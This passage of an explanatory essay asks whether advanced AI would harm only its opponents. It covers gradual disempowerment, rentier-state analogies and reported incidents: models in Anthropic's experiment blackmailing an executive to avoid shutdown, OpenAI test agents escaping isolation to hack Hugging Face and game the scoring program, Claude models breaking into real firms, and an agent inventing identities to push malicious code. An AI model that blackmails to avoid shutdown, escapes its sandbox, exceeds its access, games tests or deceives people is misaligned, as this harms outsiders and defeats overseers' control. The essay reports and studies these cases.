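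The example assumes that a lead lasts. If each bloc had its own territory and could never take the other's, the slower one would finish filling its territory a month later, and it would again lose very little by pausing. Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That AI would then be in the same position as one that had never had a rival.

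### Whether AIs could agree to hold back

An agreement to pause for a month would take almost nothing from either bloc, since each would still have half of the total. Even if only one of them cared about people, it could offer the other something small in return for pausing too. The difficulty is that each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

Factories and power plants give off heat that satellites can detect, so each bloc could watch for cheating. A bloc that broke the agreement would get 50.6 per cent of the total if its rival noticed and resumed building within a day, but 67 per cent if the rival took a month to notice. AIs that could inspect each other's industry closely might therefore find restraint much easier than the first example suggests.

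But a bloc could stop building factories while secretly designing better ones, and a satellite would not detect the design work. Rivals can agree to hold back, but they tend to keep competing in whatever the agreement leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers but not the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships, so the powers competed to build cruisers instead. Japan later withdrew from the treaty.

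More rivals would make an agreement harder to keep. If one of ten equal blocs paused alone for a month, its share would fall from 10 per cent to about 5, and it would have nine others to watch. The AIs could also make peace by dividing Earth and space among themselves, without setting anything aside for people.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could harm people even if the AIs never fought and always did what their owners asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies and governments might replace people with AI because it worked better and cost less. Those that refused would lose out to rivals that used AI, and people could end up with no control over their future even though no AI had tried to take it.

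People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But economies, states and cultures also serve people because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that civilisation suits people mostly because they are extremely useful to it, so it will probably suit them less when human thinking is no longer useful.

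The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, which she has because someone pays her to work. If AIs did the work instead, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

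Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push firms to rely on AI instead of people. A firm that had people check every decision might be too slow to compete. Firms can copy an AI almost at once, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must pay people a minimum wage and follow safety rules for them, but have few such duties towards AIs. And if young people expect AIs to take a job, they may not train for it, which would leave employers even more reliant on AI.

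The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people may be well off but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Suppose people's total income grows by 3 per cent a year while the economy doubles every year. After ten years their income is about a third higher, but the economy is about 1,000 times larger. If they received all of the economy's income at the start, their share would have fallen to about 0.13 per cent.

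In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even food and shelter. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or other customers might pay more, leading firms to stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Things that needed only computing, such as entertainment, might still be very cheap. The paper's simplified graph, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, shows wages rising at first and then collapsing shortly before machines can do every task. If that is right, rising wages would not show that people were safe.

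### Cultures and governments that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread. An idea can spread even if it harms people, but until now it has needed living people to pass it on. The Shakers, a Christian group whose members do not marry or have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If AIs could spread a belief among themselves, it could survive even if it were very bad for the people who held it.

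*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises this point in particular. The notes restate the point in economic terms: cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

AIs have already helped to preserve a cultural pattern on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and defensive personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text that developers use to train new models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little damage, and developers now usually train such behaviour out of their products, so people still control this kind of pattern when they notice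 it.

People might also turn to AIs for affection, advice and news, because AIs have more patience and time than humans. Human culture could even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities remain marginal in the countries around them.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Rulers have often built schools and extended political rights because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing and fighting, rulers would lose those reasons. Better surveillance could also let them stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but AIs would write the laws and advise the politicians, and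 voters might not understand what they were choosing between.

### Why one system might not rescue another

People might hope that a government would protect them from an economy that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it:

- The influence that one system has on another can also harm people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.
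- Fixing one system can put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while it no longer depended on them for taxes.
- The same pressures to use AI apply to companies, governments and individuals, so all three may move in the same direction.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests measuring how much of the economy AIs control, requiring people to oversee important decisions, and taxing AI revenue. But a country that adopted strict rules might fall behind one that didn't, so the paper argues that such measures would need international agreement. It also says that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

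Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control of Earth to AIs and die out as a result. He expects pollution, exhausted resources or war to kill people once AI-run industries can supply each other without human help. Most of this harm would be incidental, like the heat from an AI's factories. His forecast is one person's judgement, and it is much higher than many others.

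### Whether people could take back control

People can rely on something without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace the decision-maker. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose real influence over society and have no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets an AI run its buses can still replace the AI, as long as somebody knows how to run the buses without it and has the authority to do so.

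The process might also stop by itself. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe gradual disempowerment, assume that AI improves without interruption while people lose power. That is a big assumption, because advanced chips depend on stable trade among many countries, and a government facing mass unemployment and riots might be unable to protect the factories and power lines AI needs. An economic collapse could halt AI development, but it would also hurt many bystanders.

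The problem is also hard to notice in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may lose control of military AI in steps so small that they notice only after they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of this gradual disempowerment, which researchers would need before they could measure it. For now, someone could call almost any new use of AI a step towards it.

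*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a related problem in how people use language models today. It considers an AI's advice harmful when the advice distorts a person's picture of reality or leads her to judgements that do not reflect her own values, but it doesn't count following advice as harmful in itself. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If so, the first people to lose influence might blame better-equipped colleagues and have little reason to see a wider pattern.

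### States that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, with more emphasis on money and government. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. An AI that did all the work would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Drago and Laine compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Such a state needs a few people to extract and ship the oil, but it gains little by educating everyone else. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the poor results that often follow. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and needs some workers, while AI would keep improving and could eventually do those workers' jobs too.

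They also use the comparison to answer people who say that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well want a human teacher for their children, but somebody still has to pay for the school, and a government that no longer benefited from educated workers would have less reason to fund it.

Some resource-rich countries treat their people well, so the comparison needs testing. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. In *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, Torvik (2009) reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly than others on average over four decades, but he is more interested in the differences among them, and contrasts Nigeria and Venezuela with Norway and Botswana. Scholars disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic, and some careful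 studies find no effect.

Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil, and that few countries are so well prepared. Norway is therefore a good precedent for other strong democracies, but not for most of the world. It is also an imperfect precedent for an economy run by AI, because Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more revealing comparison. Both were very poor around 1970, both spent decades under one autocrat, and both later received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 but were still at 109.

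Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers in oil states spend money on ordinary people when they fear that a movement will overthrow them. Their main case is Oman, where rebels fought the sultan in the 1960s and 1970s, and they also tested the idea with data on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world. If they are right, many Omanis benefited because some Omanis threatened the sultan's rule. That would count against the view that people are safest when they don't stand in anyone's way.

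Drago and Laine doubt that threats would work against a state with advanced AI, because it could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. They add that a ruler who buys people off can always go back to repression. So they conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, while citizens receive free healthcare and schooling and can often get secure government jobs. If states treated people only according to how useful their work was, the foreigners would do better than the citizens. Political standing clearly matters too, and it might protect people whose work had lost its value, but only if they have that standing. Norway's fund belongs to Norwegians, and a farmer in a country with no AI companies would have no claim on the wealth that AI produced elsewhere.

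### People who do not work today

The best objection to both arguments is that modern societies already support many people who don't work. Pensioners, children and people with severe disabilities pay little or no income tax, yet most rich countries look after them reasonably well. This is partly because they have relatives who care about them and who work and vote, and partly because most workers expect to grow old and need support themselves.

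The people who pay for pensions today are mostly human workers, who can strike or vote out a government that stops paying pensioners. If AIs took over all the work that matters, pensioners would keep these workers' sympathy but lose the benefit of their bargaining power. Sympathy has sometimes failed to protect people. The Nazi government murdered several hundred thousand disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on everyone else.

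Great wealth could also make supporting people very cheap. Giving 8.1 billion people $20,000 each a year would cost about $160 trillion, more than the world economy's current annual output of about $110 trillion. If output doubled ten times, and land and energy did not become much more expensive, the same payments would take about 0.14 per cent of it.

Drago and Laine warn that a state which paid its people an income could fall behind its competitors. If one of the two blocs gave up 0.14 per cent of its size every year for ten years to pay such an income, it would end up with 49.6 per cent of the total instead of 50. It would lose much more by pausing for a week. Once states were very rich, competition would give them only a weak reason to stop supporting people, but still a strong reason not to slow down their industry to protect the climate.

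The early years would be harder. After only one doubling, the same payments would take nearly three-quarters of world output, so governments would have to pay far less or support far fewer people. People who lost their jobs at that stage could be in serious trouble even if great wealth was only a few years away. Even once the payments became cheap, somebody with power would still have to choose to make them.

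### Whether elites would be safer

Drago and Laine expect that when AI replaces workers, people who already own a lot of capital will gain a permanent advantage, because money could then buy any kind of labour. The 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* disputes this. It imagines a society in which AIs do all the work, a government enforces the law, and a small group of shareholders owns everything. The shareholders run nothing and command no army, so their wealth depends entirely on the government respecting their property.

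Governments today have a practical reason to respect property, because people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the results. An obedient AI would keep working no matter who owned its company, so a government at war might seize the company's factories and lose nothing by it. Something similar can happen without AI. In 2003, Russia's government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state-owned company later acquired most of his oil business.

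Rich people often have more influence over governments than the essay allows, and it admits that this is the point its critics will dispute. But owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee power when the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The essay then applies the same reasoning to presidents and generals. They sleep, know less than their AIs, and take longer to decide. In a conflict, a state that waited for its leaders might lose to one that didn't, so each state would let its AIs decide more, until its leaders were only approving choices the AIs had prepared. Leaders can also override AIs, so an AI that wanted to seize power would have more reason to target them than to target a bus driver. If people instead lost influence gradually through competition,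 leaders would probably be among the last to lose theirs, and in the meantime could afford better food, land and protection than the driver could.

This last step is the weakest part of the essay, because it assumes that states can't agree to keep people in charge. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though a machine could decide faster. They announced no way to check that either side was keeping the agreement.

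## What the conduct of AI systems shows so far

By 2026, AI agents could work for days with little supervision, and some harmed companies and people who had never opposed them. Their conduct is a first test of the idea that AI systems harm only those who stand in their way. The test is limited because these agents were working on tasks people had given them and had far less power than takeover arguments assume.

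### An executive with a secret

The best-known experiments on targeted harm are in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive will shut it down and replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. His power to shut the model down makes him an obvious target, and the affair gives the model a way to stop him.

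Many of the models threatened to expose the executive. In 100 trials per model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him 96 times, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so 80 times, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 times. *Agentic Misalignment* also describes a deliberately far-fetched scenario in which the executive is trapped in a room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some trials.

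The researchers then varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the goal it had been given, such as making American industry more competitive, conflicted with the firm's new plans. Either condition alone was enough to lead models to do harm. Models blackmailed the executive to avoid replacement even when the firm still shared their goal, and they leaked secret documents when the firm's plans conflicted with their goal, even though nobody meant to replace them. When neither condition applied, most models did no harm, but a few still did on rare occasions.

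This result is the best experimental support for the view that an AI would leave people alone if they didn't obstruct it. The models could still read about the affair, but they hardly ever used it against a man who was no threat to them. However, the version with no threat and no conflict also gave the models nothing to gain by hurting him, so it doesn't show how they would treat a harmless person who had something they could use.

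Even in the main scenario, the harm would have extended beyond the executive. One model threatened to tell his wife, according to a description of the experiments reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study of how the wording of such reports affects readers. She had no authority over the model and didn't know it existed. The description also raises the possibility of a model acting early against a person or group that could become a threat later, which Soares fears on a much larger scale.

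These rates come from models that are all now more than a year old. Anthropic has since reported that its newer Claude models never use blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but developers know the scenario well and can train models to handle similar ones. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested.

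### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a particular program and retrieve a hidden code to prove it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many of them found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

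METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents joined the attack. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

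Hugging Face had done nothing to obstruct the agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several of its services' credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it hosts for the public. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, so the attack made work for people who had even less to do with the test.

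OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private collections of the company's code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The incident also harmed others on a smaller scale. OpenAI found that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. They used one as a staging post and another to store data. They looked at what was in the other two but did not use them in the attack.

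The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought the company had something they could use to pass the test, so the harm to the company was a means to their goal rather than a side effect. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to pass the test, which is accurate only in the sense that nobody wanted the attack.

### What the agents wanted from it

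When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, on 21 July, it said the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR's later investigation found that most were more interested in how the test was scored. Many agents had already got their flag by cheating, but believed the scoring program would reject it. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program.

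METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computing infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
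| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons involves seeing Hugging Face as an enemy. The third is close to what Omohundro expected of his chess-playing robot. The agents' goal was as narrow as the robot's, but many of them sought resources that belonged to someone else.

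The attack on Hugging Face could not have helped the agents. OpenAI found that its version of the scoring program checked only whether an agent had the right flag, not how the agent got it. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier without attacking Hugging Face.

They did not know this, so the incident is only weak evidence against Christiano's argument that an AI would give up a little to spare people. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done honestly. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. To an agent, leaving Hugging Face alone might have meant failing completely rather than giving up a little of what it wanted.

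The agents' written reasoning is more worrying. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical, but METR found that these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent dealt with its doubts by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined in.

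Some of the same agents were generous to each other. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. This looks a little like Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will mostly be interested in other AIs. But OpenAI believes the agents' habit of communicating came from training in which it taught models to work in teams, so their behaviour may reflect that training more than a general tendency of AIs.

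### Three companies and a software maintainer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had misunderstood each other.

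The first organisation shared its name with an invented company in the test, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real organisation instead. The model took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the real organisation's live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm it found.

The second was a security company that the model, Claude Mythos 5, did not know existed. The model had put harmful software online to attack an invented company, and anyone could download it for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to the security company. Up to this point the harm was incidental, because the model gained nothing from most of the systems its software reached. But the software also sent back the security company's login details, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

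In the third case, an experimental model could not reach its assigned target, so it looked for another. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

Anthropic had managed to contact two companies by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed anything, so these victims were not knowingly opposing the AI.

In a fourth case, an AI agent targeted a person. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges in late July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software that anyone may use and help to improve. Scientific American reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers,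 invented online identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code.

The maintainer refused. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it knows of no real-world harm from the agents' attempts and is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Everyone who relied on the project trusted the maintainer, and an AI could use that trust. The maintainer was a bystander at first but became an obstacle by refusing the request. The software's users were also bystanders. If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have reached them without the agent ever learning who they were.

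### How much these cases can show

The incidents are strong evidence that today's AI systems do not limit harm to their opponents. They are weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The models were trying to capture a flag in a hacking test because they had been told to, and that task required attacking something. An agent asked to plan a holiday would have had much less reason to break into anything.

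The two companies' cases also differ in what the AI systems believed about their targets. For most of each run, Anthropic's models thought the systems they attacked were part of an exercise, and their instructions had encouraged this. Someone who fires a gun on a film set after being told it is loaded with blanks has not shown a willingness to kill. The OpenAI agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company and that nobody had authorised them to attack it, so their conduct is better evidence of how little weight they gave to an outsider's interests.

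Even Anthropic's models did not all believe throughout that the setting was staged. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Among other things, it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the setting was staged.

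Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked this behaviour, and OpenAI says its own would have detected it. If they are right, a customer's agent is much less likely to do the same thing. But those safeguards mostly watch or restrict a model from outside, so an AI that had escaped human control would have escaped them too. In this one respect, the tests resembled a takeover more than ordinary use does.

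None of the AI systems in these incidents had to decide what to do with people it no longer needed, and none could have ignored human resistance. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The attack faded when many of the agents, including those organising it, stopped running at once. A single maintainer defeated Mythos 5's plan by refusing to approve some code.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how often agents harm outsiders. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unauthorised actions in about one attempt in 12. The two sets of tests gave the models different tasks and different opportunities to reach the internet. The rates therefore do not show that one set of models was 2,000 times more dangerous than the other.

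### Restraint towards outsiders

A few agents did hold back. METR found one that described the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted the company's servers but decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks". But it kept exploring the company's systems.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the attack. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. But an indifferent agent might have behaved the same way, because deleting the servers would not have helped the agents pass the test and might have destroyed the information they were looking for.

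In a better example, restraint meant giving up something useful. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents whether they objected. Another agent vetoed the idea, saying it would be an attempt to manipulate a real person. The first agent accepted this and did not send the email. Both were willing to take part in a large break-in at a company, but not to deceive one individual. About two weeks later, in AISI's tests, Mythos 5 did try to deceive an individual, so not every model showed this restraint.

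The clearest case of restraint is Anthropic's third incident. The experimental model noticed that the system it had broken into had no connection with the test, concluded that the company was real, and stopped unprompted, though it had already done some of the damage. It was the newest of the three Claude models involved. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

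Holding back is better than joining in, but it is a fairly weak form of concern for others, because an agent could also report what it saw. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought of telling a human about the attack or the cheating, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one.

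### Deaths involving AI systems

Most people who have died in incidents involving AI were not opposing anything. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents in April 2025 for cases in which people had died or could have died, and sorted them into five categories.

- Robots account for more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 are fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars, and about 15 involve weapons or other military uses.
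- Essential services include policing, health care and welfare. In one case, a system that listens for gunfire played a part in a police raid in which a teenager died.
- Hazardous guidance includes the directions of navigation apps that led people to their deaths.
- Algorithmic recommendations include deaths by accident or suicide after social media had allegedly influenced the victims with the content it promoted.
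- Conversational agents are chatbots that act as companions. In two cases, people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had contributed to a suicide.

Most of these deaths look like incidental harm. When a car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, or a navigation app sends a driver down a dangerous road, the harm does not help the system do its task. Recommendation systems are a less clear case because they depend on people's attention, but a user's death does not help them get it. In several of the essential services, the victims were people the system was supposed to protect.

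The military cases are different, because weapons are meant to kill particular people. But in almost all of them, a human operator chose to attack. Tuovinen names two cases, one in Libya and one in Ukraine, in which drones may have attacked without a human decision. In both cases, people had still chosen which side the drones fought on.

None of the five categories covers people whom an AI killed because they might switch it off. This doesn't tell us much about future systems, since a car's software cannot plan to protect itself. It does show that machines can kill people without being in conflict with them, and that so far this has been much more common than killing people because of a conflict.

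The survey can't show how common such deaths are. Tuovinen sorted the cases alone, and he describes his findings as tentative and his search as incomplete. AI's part in the deaths is often unclear. Many industrial robots follow fixed programs, surgeons control surgical robots, and in many of the Tesla crashes nobody has established whether the driver-assistance system was switched on. A count of deaths also leaves out anyone whose life an AI system saved. The search took place more than a year before the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about agents that can work by themselves for days.

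### Electricity bills

AI has also harmed bystanders by raising their electricity bills, a harm that no incident database would record. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Customers cover these payments through their bills. The payments came to about $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

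Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, recalculated the auction without the existing and expected demand from data centres, and the total fell to about $5.4 billion. By this estimate, data centres had added $9.3 billion, or about $140 for each person the grid serves. Households that had never used a chatbot paid part of this increase, though shops and factories also paid part of it, and many data centres do work unrelated to AI.

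This is a mild example of data centres and people competing for electricity. No AI decided to cause it. People chose to build the data centres, and other people wrote the rules for dividing the bill.

People could therefore change those rules. In July 2025, regulators in Ohio ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they had asked for, even if they used less. The order was meant to keep other customers from paying for power lines built for the data centres.
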